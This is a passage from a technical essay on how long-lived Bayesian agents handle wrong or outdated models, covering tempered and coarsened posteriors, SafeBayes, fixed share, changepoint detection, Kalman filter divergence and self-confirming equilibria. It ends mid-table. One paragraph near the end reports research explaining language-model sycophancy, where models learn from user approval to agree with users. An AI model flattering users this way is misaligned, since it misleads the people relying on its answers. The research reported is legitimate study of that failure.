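Each observation now adds w times its usual amount to the log-odds. With w = 0.01, 100 copies of a reading count as one reading, so the agent gets exactly the posterior it would have had without the fault.

Raising a likelihood to a power looks arbitrary, since Bayes' rule follows from the laws of probability and this doesn't. Jewson reviews a justification that does not need a correct model. The ordinary posterior is the distribution q over hypotheses that minimises

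(average of −log P(D | h) under q) + KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term penalises hypotheses that fit the data badly, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. The expression does not require any hypothesis to be true. A tempered posterior multiplies the first term by w, so a designer who trusts the likelihood less can reduce its influence by lowering w.

Choosing w is difficult when nobody knows about the fault. For a single parameter, w = V/J gives the posterior the same variance as the sandwich formula. In the example with a true standard deviation of 3, w is 1/9. But the usual estimate of J assumes that the entries are independent, so it would not account for the copied readings at all. The designer would have to calculate J from whole blocks of data, which requires suspecting that neighbouring entries are related.

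Jewson points out that when a model has several parameters, one learning rate generally can't correct all the widths at once. If the logging fault affected the thermometer but not the pressure gauge, a learning rate of 0.01 would make the error bar on the pressure ten times too wide. Some methods therefore change the shape of the log-likelihood instead of multiplying it by a single number.

The field, which Jewson describes as new and fast-moving, has no standard way to set w. Existing methods aim to match the information expected from an experiment, approximate the spread obtained by randomly reweighting the data, or produce intervals that contain the target at their stated rate. In *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, Onizuka (2026) derives a formula for the w that brings the tempered posterior closest to a normal distribution with the sandwich covariance. One version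 of the formula never gives a larger w than the older information-matching rule, so it tends to produce wider beliefs.

Another recent proposal was to choose w by checking whether data simulated from the tempered posterior resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that this can fail completely in a standard linear model with normal noise. If the noise variance is known, the result of the check is the same for every w. If it is unknown and has a standard uninformative prior, the result does not depend on the data, so the method effectively fixes w in advance. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, give conditions under which the estimates still converge however w depends on the data, but this doesn't show which w gives the posterior the right width.

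Tempering also makes no meaningful difference to predictions once the sample is moderately large, as McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. In the example of the copied readings, the forecast for one new temperature reading has a standard deviation of 1.00005σ before tempering and 1.005σ afterwards, because most of the uncertainty comes from the reading's own scatter. The fault therefore wouldn't be noticeable in the agent's daily forecasts. Tempering matters when a decision depends on the average itself, for example on whether a component's long-run temperature is above a safe limit.

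### Points that look too easy

Misspecification can also damage the forecasts themselves. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) gave a Bayesian agent a regression problem with up to 50 inputs. The true outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. The agent could choose how many inputs to include, and its hypothesis class contained the correct formula. Its only mistake was to assume that the noise variance was constant. In fact, each data point had an equal chance of being ordinary, with a noise variance of 1/20, or "easy", with all inputs and the outcome exactly zero.

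Over 30 runs, the standard posterior favoured models with far too many inputs and overstated its own accuracy, even though the easy points lie exactly on the correct line. Until about 100 observations, its squared error was roughly three times that of the best model. It then recovered slowly, taking much longer when the agent could choose among 100 inputs. When the noise really was constant, standard Bayes did very well with either number of inputs.

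An average of hypotheses can match a distribution that no single hypothesis describes. If an agent is unsure about many coefficients, its averaged forecast is wide where the inputs are large and narrow where they are all zero, as it would be if the noise varied with the inputs. The unnecessary inputs therefore improve the averaged forecast's log-likelihood but make its central prediction worse. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. In one run, after about 90 observations, the average had outperformed the best single hypothesis by a margin that would have a probability below 1 in 10 trillion if the model and prior were right.

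Their remedy, SafeBayes, tries a list of learning rates, in this experiment from 1 down to 1/256. For each one it goes through the data in order, forms the tempered posterior from the observations so far, and scores the next observation. It then picks the rate with the lowest total score. The score is

average over the posterior of [−log P(xᵢ | h)],

whereas the usual Bayesian score takes the average inside the logarithm. The two-hypothesis coin shows the difference. An agent with half its probability on 20 percent heads and half on 80 percent forecasts a fair coin perfectly, so its usual score is log 2, or 0.69 per flip. SafeBayes scores each hypothesis separately and gets 0.92. It gives no credit for errors that cancel in the average, so it favours learning rates at which the individual hypotheses predict well.

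In the 50-input experiment, SafeBayes chose learning rates below 1 and needed about twice as many observations as it did with a correct model. The doubling is about what one would expect, because half the points carried hardly any information. In a related test with polynomials and 100 observations, it chose a rate of about 0.4. Choosing the rate by ordinary Bayesian methods failed, as did several standard model-selection methods.

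Grünwald and van Ommen admit they picked the experiment to cause problems for Bayesian updating, and the effect shrinks if the easy points vary slightly. But they also cite de Heide, who found the same pattern in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in air pollution measurements from London. A machine that records nothing unusual for most of its life may well produce many easy points.

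Grünwald and van Ommen's *Supplementary material* lists the limits of the method. The proof that it works assumes a fixed limit on how many times likelier one hypothesis can be than another, and the proof uses an average of all the posteriors so far instead of the latest one. The chosen rate also depends on the order of the data, which is less of a drawback for an agent whose observations arrive in a natural order. Tempering also can't help if the prior gives too little weight to the region around the best hypothesis.

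A learning rate far below 1 may indicate that the model needs changing, but it is only a rough sign. In one experiment, SafeBayes usually chose a rate of 1/2 or 1/4 even though the model was correct and the prior was suitable.

### Setting a tolerance in advance

A fixed power slows the growth of certainty but doesn't stop it. With w = 0.01, an agent that collects a million observations still counts them as 10,000. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose a *coarsened posterior*, which does set a limit. Instead of assuming that the model produced exactly the observed data, the agent assumes only that the model produced data with nearly the same distribution. If "nearly" means a KL divergence of about 1/α, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

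w = 1/(1 + n/α).

The effective number of observations, nw, never exceeds α. The designer chooses α by deciding how large an error in the data to tolerate. For a coin that should land heads half the time, Miller and Dunson take α = 1/(2ε²), where ε is the tolerated error in the observed frequency. A tolerance of 2 percentage points gives α = 1,250.

Suppose the coin is fair but a recording fault makes it appear to land heads 51 percent of the time. An agent starts by assigning half its probability to the coin being fair and spreads the rest over all possible biases. The table gives the agent's posterior probability that the coin is fair when exactly 51 or 56 percent of the recorded flips are heads.

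| Flips | Standard, 51% heads | Coarsened, 51% heads | Coarsened, 56% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 94% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 96% | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.00005% | 96% | 0.4% |

The standard agent eventually treats the small recording fault as overwhelming evidence against a fair coin. The coarsened agent ignores the fault but still reacts to a discrepancy well beyond its tolerance.

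Coarsening the posterior helps most when an agent is choosing between models of different complexity. Miller and Dunson generated data from two groups with slightly lopsided distributions and fitted a model that assumed symmetrical, normal groups. The standard posterior kept adding groups as the data grew, because several small normal groups can approximate a lopsided one. The coarsened posterior gave two groups. A rover that classifies terrain could similarly keep adding kinds of sand because real sand doesn't match the idealised description in its model.

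Coarsening prevents the agent from learning beyond a certain precision, even if its model turns out to be better than the designer feared. Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, note that if nobody knows a suitable tolerance, finding one can mean running a slow sampling program dozens of times. They report that coarsening worked well in many of their experiments but failed in some simple ones, and that it has no formal guarantee of correctness.

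### Replacing the likelihood

A tempered posterior still uses the log-likelihood to decide which hypothesis fits best, so it ends up near the same hypothesis as the ordinary posterior. A designer can change this by using a different measure of fit. A *Gibbs posterior* replaces the negative log-likelihood with any loss function ℓ:

P(h | D) ∝ P(h) exp[−w Σ ℓ(xᵢ, h)].

The designer chooses ℓ to suit the task, which protects against a model that fits well by a standard unrelated to the mission. Squared error leads the agent to the mean of the outcomes, and absolute error leads it to the median. But Jewson warns that a loss function has no natural scale. Multiplying it by ten leaves the best hypothesis unchanged but makes the posterior much narrower, so the designer has to calibrate w here too, usually against the sandwich covariance for the chosen loss.

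One common reason to change the loss is that the log-likelihood is very sensitive to outliers. The penalty −log P(x | h) grows without limit as the probability of x approaches zero, so a single wild reading can outweigh many ordinary ones. The traditional remedy is a model with heavier tails, which expects occasional wild readings. Another is to use the *β-divergence*, which for a model with density p(x | θ) has the loss

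ℓ(x, θ) = −p(x | θ)ᵝ/β + [1/(1 + β)] ∫ p(z | θ)¹⁺ᵝ dz.

As β approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary log-likelihood loss, apart from a constant. For larger β, the loss multiplies each reading's influence on the estimate by p(x | θ)ᵝ. If the model is normal and β is 0.5, a reading one standard deviation from the centre gets 78 percent of the weight of a reading at the centre, and one six standard deviations away gets about 0.01 percent.

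A larger β gives more protection against bad readings but wastes more information if the model is right. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) addresses estimating β and w together, which earlier work had not done. The β-divergence also carries a risk in unfamiliar surroundings, because it discounts an extreme slip reading equally whether it comes from a faulty sensor or from the rover's first contact with loose sand. The designer should therefore make sure that another part of the system still examines the discounted readings.

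### Why tempering cannot reach untested conditions

None of these methods can give an agent information about conditions it has not observed. The survey vehicle's 10,000 gentle crossings each added zero to the log-odds between hypotheses A and B. Multiplying by w leaves that at zero, so the vehicle still assigns A a probability of 99 percent and forecasts a 1.5 percent chance of failure at 20 degrees. Even setting w to zero, which discards the whole record, would not change that forecast. Likewise, tempering would widen the probe's belief about the sum of its two valve weights, but its belief about their difference would stay at the prior's 0 ± 1.41.

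The rover with the straight-line model is slightly better off, because a wider posterior for the line also widens its forecast at 20 degrees. But the rover would have to count its 10,000 drives as about six to bring the true slip rate within two standard deviations. No method that looks for misfit in the record would choose such a small power, since the line fits gentle slopes well and V and J are nearly equal there. The sandwich covariance measures how much the estimate would vary if the rover repeated its drives on the same slopes, not how wrong the line is on steeper ones.

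### Should the designer fix the model instead?

Tempering can look like a way to avoid finding out what is wrong with a model, and in several of these examples a better model is clearly preferable. Deleting the copied readings would correct the temperature without affecting the pressure, and letting the noise vary would remove the cause of the trouble with the easy points. A curved slip model would improve the forecasts on steep ground, which no choice of w can do. Miller and Dunson agree that when a fault in the data is easy to model, modeling it is the most sensible course.

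They reply that this is often impractical. The designer may not understand the process well enough to write down an adequate model, and a complicated one takes longer to build and more computation to run. It may also be harder to interpret, which matters if engineers have to use the agent's parameters to find out why a wheel is slipping. Jewson adds that even very complex models can be misspecified.

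The reply is convincing for small faults that nobody can identify, particularly on a machine with little computing power. It is much weaker when engineers can see a pattern in the errors, because tempering would throw away information that could improve the model. If the agent keeps its original readings as well as its tempered posterior, engineers can still fit a better model when they find the cause.

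## Letting beliefs change when the environment changes

A tempered posterior helps an agent whose hypotheses were never quite right. A long-lived agent also has to cope with hypotheses that become wrong after decades of being right, because the climate shifts or a part wears out. Ordinary Bayesian updating handles such changes badly, and it does worse the longer the agent has run.

### Thirty years to unlearn thirty years

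Suppose a station on another planet records each day whether the wind blows from the east. Under hypothesis A it does so on 80 percent of days, and under hypothesis B on 20 percent. If A is true, each day changes the log-odds of A against B by an average of

0.8 log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.8) = 0.6 log 4 ≈ 0.83.

Thirty years of daily records add about 9,100 to the log odds favoring A over B. Then the prevailing wind reverses, and B becomes the correct description. Each day's record now subtracts 0.83 on average, so the station needs another thirty years, give or take about six months, to return to even odds. For nearly all of that time, it forecasts an east wind with 80 percent probability, although the wind is from the east on only 20 percent of days.

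The station applies Bayes' rule correctly. But both of its hypotheses assume that the rate never changes, so a record from its first year counts as much as yesterday's. Ten years after the reversal, the wind has still blown from the east on 65 percent of all recorded days, which is closer to A's 80 percent than to B's rate. The true description, "A for thirty years, then B", isn't one of the station's hypotheses.

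A program that stores probabilities directly would do even worse, because ordinary double-precision arithmetic can't store a positive number smaller than about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. B's probability would fall below that in about two and a half years, and the computer would round it to zero. No later evidence could then raise it. Storing log-odds instead avoids the rounding but not the thirty-year delay.

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum probability for every hypothesis. If the minimum is one in a million, the log-odds can't exceed 13.8, and the station returns to even odds about 17 days after the reversal. A higher minimum shortens the delay, but then a short run of unusual days can make the station switch to B when nothing has changed.

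| Lowest probability allowed | Average time to even odds after a reversal | Average time until a false switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 17 days | 6,400 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 days | 6 years |
| 1 in 100 | 6 days | 18 months |

Lowering the floor reduces the frequency of false switches roughly in proportion, but increases the delay only logarithmically. A very low floor is therefore a good choice here.

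### What one shift costs

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) analyses this problem in a market where each investor repeatedly divides its wealth among the possible outcomes of the next round, and only the money placed on the outcome that occurs pays off. An investor who wants the fastest long-run growth divides its wealth in proportion to the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes, so its log wealth depends on the log of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Its *regret* is how far its total log wealth falls short of a benchmark, usually the log wealth it would have had under the best fixed division chosen with hindsight.

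An investor survives in this market only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. A Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth meets this condition, because its expected regret never exceeds a fixed limit. It drives out *no-regret learners*, algorithms that assume almost nothing about the source of the data and guarantee only that their average regret per round goes to zero. Even a learner whose total regret grows only logarithmically with time eventually loses nearly all its wealth to the Bayesian.

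The Bayesian loses its advantage if the truth lies even slightly outside the set of hypotheses it considers, or if its updates contain small random errors in how much weight they give to old beliefs and new data. In either case, its regret grows in proportion to time, and the no-regret learner drives it out instead.

A single shift can be just as harmful. In the example Easley and colleagues use for their proof, one outcome has a probability of 3/4 for the first two-thirds of T rounds and 1/4 for the rest. The Bayesian has both distributions on its list, but on average the evidence still favours the old one in the last round, and the expected regret is at least T/23. In the wind example, the station falls about 9,100 short of a forecaster that knew about the reversal.

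Their first remedy is a regularised update. After applying Bayes' rule in round t, the agent adds a small amount to the weight of each of its K hypotheses and rescales:

new weight = (Bayesian weight + t⁻²) / (1 + K t⁻²).

The additions shrink fast enough that their total effect stays bounded, so regret remains constant if nothing changes. They also shrink slowly enough that every hypothesis keeps enough weight to recover. After thirty years of daily updates, the weight of B is still at least about 1 in 120 million, and the station would return to even odds about 22 days after the reversal. If the environment goes through n periods, each described by some hypothesis on the list, regret grows only as n log T.

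The second remedy is for an agent whose list may not contain the truth. The agent runs a no-regret learner in parallel, follows its own Bayesian forecasts at first, and tracks how far their cumulative log score lags behind the learner's. If the lag reaches a threshold that grows roughly as the square root of time, the agent switches to the learner permanently. With the settings that Easley and colleagues choose, an agent with the truth on its list has at most a 1/T chance of ever switching by mistake. In every case, the agent's total regret grows not much faster than √T.

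That guarantee is strong, but the threshold is too high when data arrive slowly. Suppose the wind blows from the east on 60 percent of days, so that neither A nor B is right. The Bayesian settles on 80 percent, and its loss is about 0.10 per day higher than that of a learner that has found the true rate. On a thirty-year mission with daily observations, the formula would take about 38 years to trigger the switch. With an observation every minute, it would take less than two weeks. The rule also measures regret against the best single fixed strategy, so it protects against a wrong list of hypotheses but doesn't ensure a quick response when the environment changes.

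### Fixed share

The regularised update is a version of an older method called *fixed share*, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1998. After each Bayesian update, every hypothesis gives up a fraction α of its weight, and the agent divides the total equally among all K of them:

new weight = (1 − α) × Bayesian weight + α/K.

This is exact Bayesian updating for an environment that, with probability α each day, draws a new hypothesis at random from the list. The agent no longer assumes that one hypothesis holds forever, so "A for thirty years, then B for thirty" now has some prior probability, about 3.4 in a million if the agent expects a draw every ten years on average. By the grain-of-truth bound, the agent's total log-likelihood loss over the sixty years is at most 12.6, compared with about 9,100 for ordinary updating.

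Setting α to K t⁻²/(1 + K t⁻²) gives the regularised update of Easley and colleagues, so their method amounts to assuming that changes become rarer as the agent ages. After thirty years, the two-hypothesis station would in effect put the chance that another draw ever occurs below 0.02 percent. That assumption suits a proof about unlimited time but is strange for a machine whose parts are wearing out. A constant α, or one that rises with age, would make more sense.

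Fixed share also changes beliefs when no evidence about them is arriving. The survey vehicle started with 99 percent on hypothesis A and was still there after 10,000 gentle crossings. With α set to 1 in 10,000 per crossing, A would drift down to 68 percent, and the forecast of failure on a 20-degree slope would rise from 1.5 to 16.7 percent. This drift is reasonable if the wheels may have changed since the tests that justified the 99 percent, but otherwise it discards sound knowledge. The designer can prevent it by redistributing the weight in the original 99-to-1 proportions instead of equally.

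### Detecting a change as it happens

Fixed share returns the agent to a known hypothesis. *Bayesian online changepoint detection*, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay described in 2007, lets it learn a new value from scratch. The agent keeps a probability w(r) for each possible *run length* r, the number of days since the last change. For each run length it also keeps a forecast, fᵣ, based only on the last r days. H is the assumed chance of a change per day. When a new observation x arrives, the agent does the following:

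1. It looks up fᵣ(x), the probability that each run length's forecast gave to x.
2. It gives run length r + 1 the weight w(r) fᵣ(x) (1 − H), for the case in which nothing changes.
3. It gives run length 0 the weight H Σ w(r) fᵣ(x), for the case in which a change comes next.
4. It rescales all the weights to sum to one, adds x to the data for each continuing run, and averages the forecasts by weight.

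Suppose the station has seen an east wind on 800 of 1,000 days, with no sign of a change, and H is 1 in 1,000. Six days then pass without an east wind. The probability of this is 0.2⁶, or 0.0064 percent, if the old run continued, and 1/7 if a new run began with all rates equally likely. Dividing the second probability by the first and multiplying by H gives odds of about 2.2 to 1 that the wind changed at the start of the six days. Counting only these two possibilities, the forecast of an east wind falls from 80 percent to about 33 percent.

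The new rate can be anything between 0 and 1, so the designer doesn't have to list it in advance. But the agent starts each new run with only its prior. The number of run lengths also grows by one a day, so practical versions drop those with negligible weight.

Outliers are a more serious problem. An agent might use a thermometer with a measurement error of 1 degree and think a change could move the average by about 10 degrees in either direction. With H at 1 in 1,000, a single reading 6 degrees from the long-run average makes the odds about 5,500 to 1 in favour of a change. One electrical glitch could therefore make the agent set aside years of data. In 2018, Jeremias Knoblauch, Jack Jewson and Theodoros Damoulas proposed a robust version that uses the β-divergence to limit the influence of extreme readings. Matias Altamirano, François-Xavier Briol and Knoblauch proposed a faster one in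 2023 that needs only simple algebra at each step. Both make the agent wait for several unusual readings before it accepts a change, so it also responds later to real changes.

### How tracking filters diverge

Engineers met the same problem in the 1960s, when they began to track spacecraft with the *Kalman filter*. The filter estimates quantities that change over time and keeps a *covariance*, which describes how uncertain the estimate is. It alternates between predicting the next values and correcting the predictions with measurements. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2017) describes the same alternation in weather forecasting, where a model may have about a billion variables.

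Luo (2009), in *Recursive Bayesian Filters for Data Assimilation*, derives the filter from Bayes' rule. For a single quantity that the designer believes to be constant, the equations reduce to

gain K = P/(P + R),
new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate),
new P = (1 − K)P.

P is the variance of the estimate, and R is the variance of the measurement error. If the filter starts with no knowledge, P is R/n after n measurements, and the gain for the nth measurement is 1/n. The ten-thousandth measurement moves the estimate by only a ten-thousandth of the difference between the two. If the quantity jumps to a new value after 10,000 measurements, the filter needs another 10,000 to move its estimate halfway to that value, as the station needed another thirty years.

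A slow drift is worse. Suppose a filter tracks a gyroscope's offset from daily measurements with a standard error of 1 unit. After 10,000 days it reports an uncertainty of 0.01. The offset then starts drifting by 0.01 units a day. After another 1,000 days the offset has moved by 10 units, but the estimate by less than half a unit. The filter's error is about a thousand times its reported uncertainty and still growing. This failure is called *filter divergence*.

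F. H. Schlee, C. J. Standish and N. F. Toda described divergence in 1967. *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter* (Price, 1968) gave conditions under which the error stays bounded even though the model is wrong. *Divergence of the Kalman filter* (Fitzgerald, 1971) distinguished "true" divergence, in which the error grows without limit, from "apparent" divergence, in which it levels off at a value too large to be useful.

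The usual remedy is *process noise*. The designer models the quantity as taking a small random step of variance Q between measurements, and the filter adds Q to P each time. The gain then stops shrinking and, when Q is small, settles near √(Q/R). The table shows the gyroscope filter after 1,000 days of drift.

| Assumed random step per day | Gain | Error caused by the drift | Uncertainty reported |
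|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00009 | 9.5, still growing | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 0.31 |

In the middle row, the assumed step is the same size as the true daily drift, yet the error is still ten times the reported uncertainty because the filter assumes random steps, which mostly cancel out, while a steady drift adds up. In the last row, the filter keeps up with the drift, but its estimate would be much less precise than necessary if the offset were constant. Tracking the drift rate as a second quantity would remove the lag without so much noise. Fitzgerald similarly found that more process noise may or may not cure divergence.

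*Fading memory* multiplies P by a factor λ, slightly above one, before each update, so that old measurements gradually lose weight. This is a form of *covariance inflation*. When the estimated quantity is constant, the gain settles at 1 − 1/λ. *Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering* (Hagar, 1973) compared age-weighting of this sort with several other remedies in simulations of an orbital rendezvous and a solar-electric spacecraft. The remedies could counter the model errors adequately, and they worked particularly well when the filter also estimated its process noise from the data.

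### From the Space Shuttle to robot maps

A filter can become overconfident even if nothing in the environment changes. Many sensors' readings follow a curve as position changes, and the extended Kalman filter approximates that curve with a straight line. When the filter is very uncertain and the measurement is very precise, this approximation makes the covariance shrink faster than the real error. *On Underweighting Nonlinear Measurements* (Zanetti, DeMars and Bishop, 2009) describes how engineers dealt with this on the Space Shuttle. Whenever the position uncertainty exceeded 1,000 metres, the filter took the part of the predicted measurement variance that came from its own uncertainty and increased it by 20 percent. A single update could then remove at most 83 percent of the gap between the predicted and actual measurements. NASA's engineers found these settings by trial and error, and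 the original work appeared only in internal memos.

Jiang, Shi and Moura (2024) prove in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* that, under fairly general assumptions, the standard update tends to understate the error when measurements are nonlinear. This overconfidence grows as the sensors become more precise, and greater precision can even increase the actual error. They also cite repeated findings that robots become overconfident after long runs of simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which a robot builds a map while working out its position on it. Their remedy recalculates the covariance after each correction and undoes harmful corrections. In simulations it often reduced errors by several orders of magnitude, without the careful tuning that covariance inflation usually needs.

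Inflation is still used, however. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (Francesch Huc and D'Amico, 2026) simulates a spacecraft that uses a single camera to approach an unfamiliar satellite. Errors in successive images are related, but the filter treats them as independent, so it counts some of the evidence more than once. To compensate, it multiplies the covariance of the relative orbit by 1.006 every five seconds. Without new measurements, that would double the variance about every ten minutes.

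In 200 trials without the inflation, the median orbit error rose only from 2.3 to 2.9 percent of the distance to the target, but the 95th percentile rose from 7.4 to 33.8 percent. An operator who looked only at typical performance would have seen little reason to keep the inflation. The inflation reduced the filter's overconfidence but didn't eliminate it. The squared error, measured in units of the filter's own variance, should average 6 for the six orbital quantities, but it was 20.6 with inflation and 78.7 without.

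Robots that map buildings must also handle objects that disappear and come back. An older method, the *persistence filter*, estimates how long a feature will last and treats its disappearance as permanent. If the robot has a 10 percent chance of missing a feature that is present and the same chance of reporting one that is absent, a feature that has been missing for 100 visits must reappear for about 100 visits before the filter registers it as present. *Perpetua* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed et al., 2025) adds a matching *emergence filter* for reappearance and switches between the two. It can also learn several patterns at once, such as a door that is open on weekdays and closed at weekends. It predicted such features more accurately than similar methods on simulated and real data.

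### When the true state has no particles left

A *particle filter* represents belief as a collection of guesses, called particles, each with a weight. It regularly copies the heavy particles and deletes the light ones. This works for beliefs of almost any shape, but the filter assigns a probability of exactly zero to any possibility with no particles. Suppose a rover thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that it is in a neighbouring valley. If it draws 1,000 particles at random from its posterior, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them is in that valley. If the rover is in fact there, it can't learn this from later measurements.

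*Dynamic Correction of Erroneous State Estimates via Diffusion Bayesian Exploration* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies the extreme case in which the source, such as a gas leak, is fixed and the filter never moves its particles. The filter can then never reach a region that the initial prior left out. The classic remedy is to scatter the particles slightly at every step, which wastes effort when the estimate is already good. The paper's alternative spreads particles into new regions and uses a statistical test to decide which moves to accept. In simulated searches for gas leaks, this method performed as well as its rivals when the prior was right and much better when the prior was wrong.

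A simpler safeguard is to place a small share of the particles at random across the whole map at every step. This resembles fixed share, but it works poorly on a large map. If ten of every thousand particles are placed at random, it may take a long time for one to land near the true position.

### What forgetting costs

An agent that forgets old data loses its knowledge of rare events first. Suppose a damaging dust storm reaches the station every five years, and the station estimates the storm rate with a fading memory of one year. Just after a storm, it estimates about one storm a year. Just before the next, the last storm's weight has fallen to e⁻⁵, or 0.7 percent, and the estimate is about one storm in 150 years, so the station assigns a storm the lowest probability just when one is due. A memory of one year may work for estimating daily wind, but estimating the storm rate requires a memory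 of decades or no forgetting.

Forgetting also can restore only hypotheses the agent already had. If the wind starts blowing from the east on half of all days, a floor or fixed share keeps both A and B available, but neither is right. Like the two-hypothesis agent with the fair coin, the station is usually fairly sure of one or the other, so its forecasts are about 30 percentage points off. Changepoint detection would find the new rate but miss a pattern such as daily alternation.

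### Choosing a forgetting rate

The designer should choose a separate forgetting rate for each quantity, starting with what could physically change it. The planet's gravity will be the same in thirty years, so the agent has no reason to forget its gravity measurements. Wheel grip, battery capacity and dust cover all change, and engineers can often estimate how fast from earlier machines.

For a list of distinct hypotheses, α or H can be roughly one over the expected number of days between changes. The guess doesn't have to be very good, because making α ten times too small delays the station's response to a reversal by log(10)/0.83, or about three days. The table of floors suggests guessing low if a false switch would be harmful, since a lower value adds little delay.

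A continuously changing quantity is less forgiving. If it takes random steps, the variance of a filter with a small constant gain K is approximately

(Q/K + KR)/2.

The first term is the error from responding too slowly, and the second is the error from following the noise. They are equal at K = √(Q/R). For a daily step of 0.01 and a measurement error of 1, the best gain is 0.01, or a memory of about 100 days. A gain ten times too high or too low makes the variance about five times larger.

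When nobody knows how fast a quantity changes, the agent can run several copies of its model with different memory lengths and weight them by how well they forecast. With ten copies and equal starting weights, its total log loss exceeds the best copy's by at most log 10, or about 2.3. But the weights on the copies can become too concentrated to shift quickly, just as the weights on the original hypotheses did. After thirty years without change, a copy that never forgets would lead one with a 100-day memory by roughly 20 in log-odds. Applying fixed share to the copies as well keeps enough weight on those with shorter memories for the agent to switch to them quickly when something changes.

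## Acting so that mistaken beliefs are tested

Forgetting old evidence helps only if new evidence arrives, and an agent gets evidence mainly about the actions it takes. How it chooses its actions therefore partly determines which of its mistaken beliefs it will discover.

### Sun or wind

Suppose a lander charges its battery each day from either a solar panel or a wind turbine, but not both. The daily yield from each source has a standard deviation of 1 unit. The lander's hypothesis class contains two models of the site.

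| | Average yield from solar | Average yield from wind |
|---|---|---|
| Model V: sunny and still | 1 | 0 |
| Model G: gloomy and windy | 0 | 2 |
| The truth: sunny and windy | 1 | 2 |

At even odds, the lander would expect 0.5 units from solar and 1 from wind, so it would choose wind. But engineers keep the turbine folded for the first 20 days. Each solar day changes the log-odds of V against G by an average of

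(1 − 0)²/2 − (1 − 1)²/2 = 0.5,

which is half the difference between the two models' squared errors. After 20 days the log-odds are about 10, and G has a probability of about 0.00005.

When the turbine unfolds, the lander expects 1 unit of energy from the panel and almost nothing from the turbine, so it keeps using the panel. Its forecasts of the panel's yield are right on average, but for the rest of the mission it collects 1 unit a day less than it would from the turbine.

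Planning further ahead would not help. With 10,000 days left, the lander estimates that it would lose about 1 unit by using wind power for a day. If G were true, switching to wind could gain it at most 2 units a day, or 20,000 in total. Multiplied by G's probability, that gain is only about 0.9 units, less than the loss, so even a one-day trial looks like a waste.

The trouble comes from the hypothesis class. No hypothesis allows for both sun and wind, so the lander counts twenty days of sunshine as evidence against wind. If the designer had included all four combinations of sunny or gloomy and windy or still, with equal weights, those twenty days would have left the chance of wind at one half, and the lander would expect 1 unit from each source. Trying the turbine for a day would then not reduce expected output, and it might reveal that the turbine produces one more unit a day than solar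 power.

### Stable false beliefs

Economists call the lander's situation a *self-confirming equilibrium*. The agent takes the best action given its beliefs, and it is right about the results of that action but may be wrong about the results of others. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the term in 1993 for games with several players, and Pierpaolo Battigalli had described a closely related idea in 1987.

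In 2016 Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo extended the idea to agents whose hypotheses are all false. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, the agent's action a is the best one given its beliefs, and those beliefs give all their weight to the hypotheses that minimise

KL(true results of a ‖ results of a predicted by h).

These are the KL-nearest hypotheses of Berk's theorem, but the agent's action now determines which hypotheses are nearest. Suppose model V put the solar yield at 1.1 instead of 1. Its forecasts would be slightly wrong every day but much closer to the truth than G's, so the lander would still settle on V and the panel. A reviewer would need about 400 days of data before the error of 0.1 reached two standard errors. In the original example, the solar forecasts have no error for a reviewer to find.

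Patience doesn't prevent this outcome either. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) proves that if an agent's choices settle on one action, that action is a *uniform* Berk–Nash equilibrium, however much the agent cares about the future. "Uniform" means that the action is best under every belief that puts all its probability on the nearest hypotheses, not just under one such belief. An agent that still saw value in experimenting would not have settled. The paper also shows that if the action is strictly best under all those beliefs, then for any probability below one, there are starting beliefs from which the agent settles on it with at least that probability. The lander has two such equilibria, solar with V and wind with G, and the folded turbine led it toward the worse one.

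A designer can look for these outcomes before launch. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this, based on a theorem of Esponda and Pouzo. The procedure starts with every available action and discards those that no belief could justify, counting only beliefs the agent could learn from the remaining actions. It repeats this until there are no more actions to discard. Under the theorem's conditions, every action the agent keeps taking in the long run is among those that remain. For the lander, both solar and wind remain, so the designer can't rule out that the lander will settle on the wrong one.

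Xu and colleagues use the theory to explain why language models flatter their users. In their account, a model that can't distinguish approval from accuracy learns from users' approval that agreeing is correct. They tested six families of language models and report that safe behaviour occurred only in narrow ranges of the rewards they tried. They conclude that a system is guaranteed to be safe only if every surviving action is acceptable. This test suits a Bayesian lander, whose designer wrote down its hypotheses, but it is much harder to apply to a language model because nobody has a list of the hypotheses it can represent.

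### Sampling from the posterior

*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is a simple way to keep an agent experimenting. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts as if that hypothesis were true, updates on the result, and draws again. An agent that assigns G a probability of 30 percent would use the turbine on 30 percent of days.

In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) analyse this method with two options and two models that may both be false. For each source, let Δ be the average change in the log-odds of V against G when the agent uses that source. If V recommends solar and G recommends wind, the signs of the two Δs determine the long-run behaviour. *Regret* here is the yield lost compared with always using the better source.

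| Regime | Sign condition | What happens to the posterior | Average regret per day |
|---|---|---|---|
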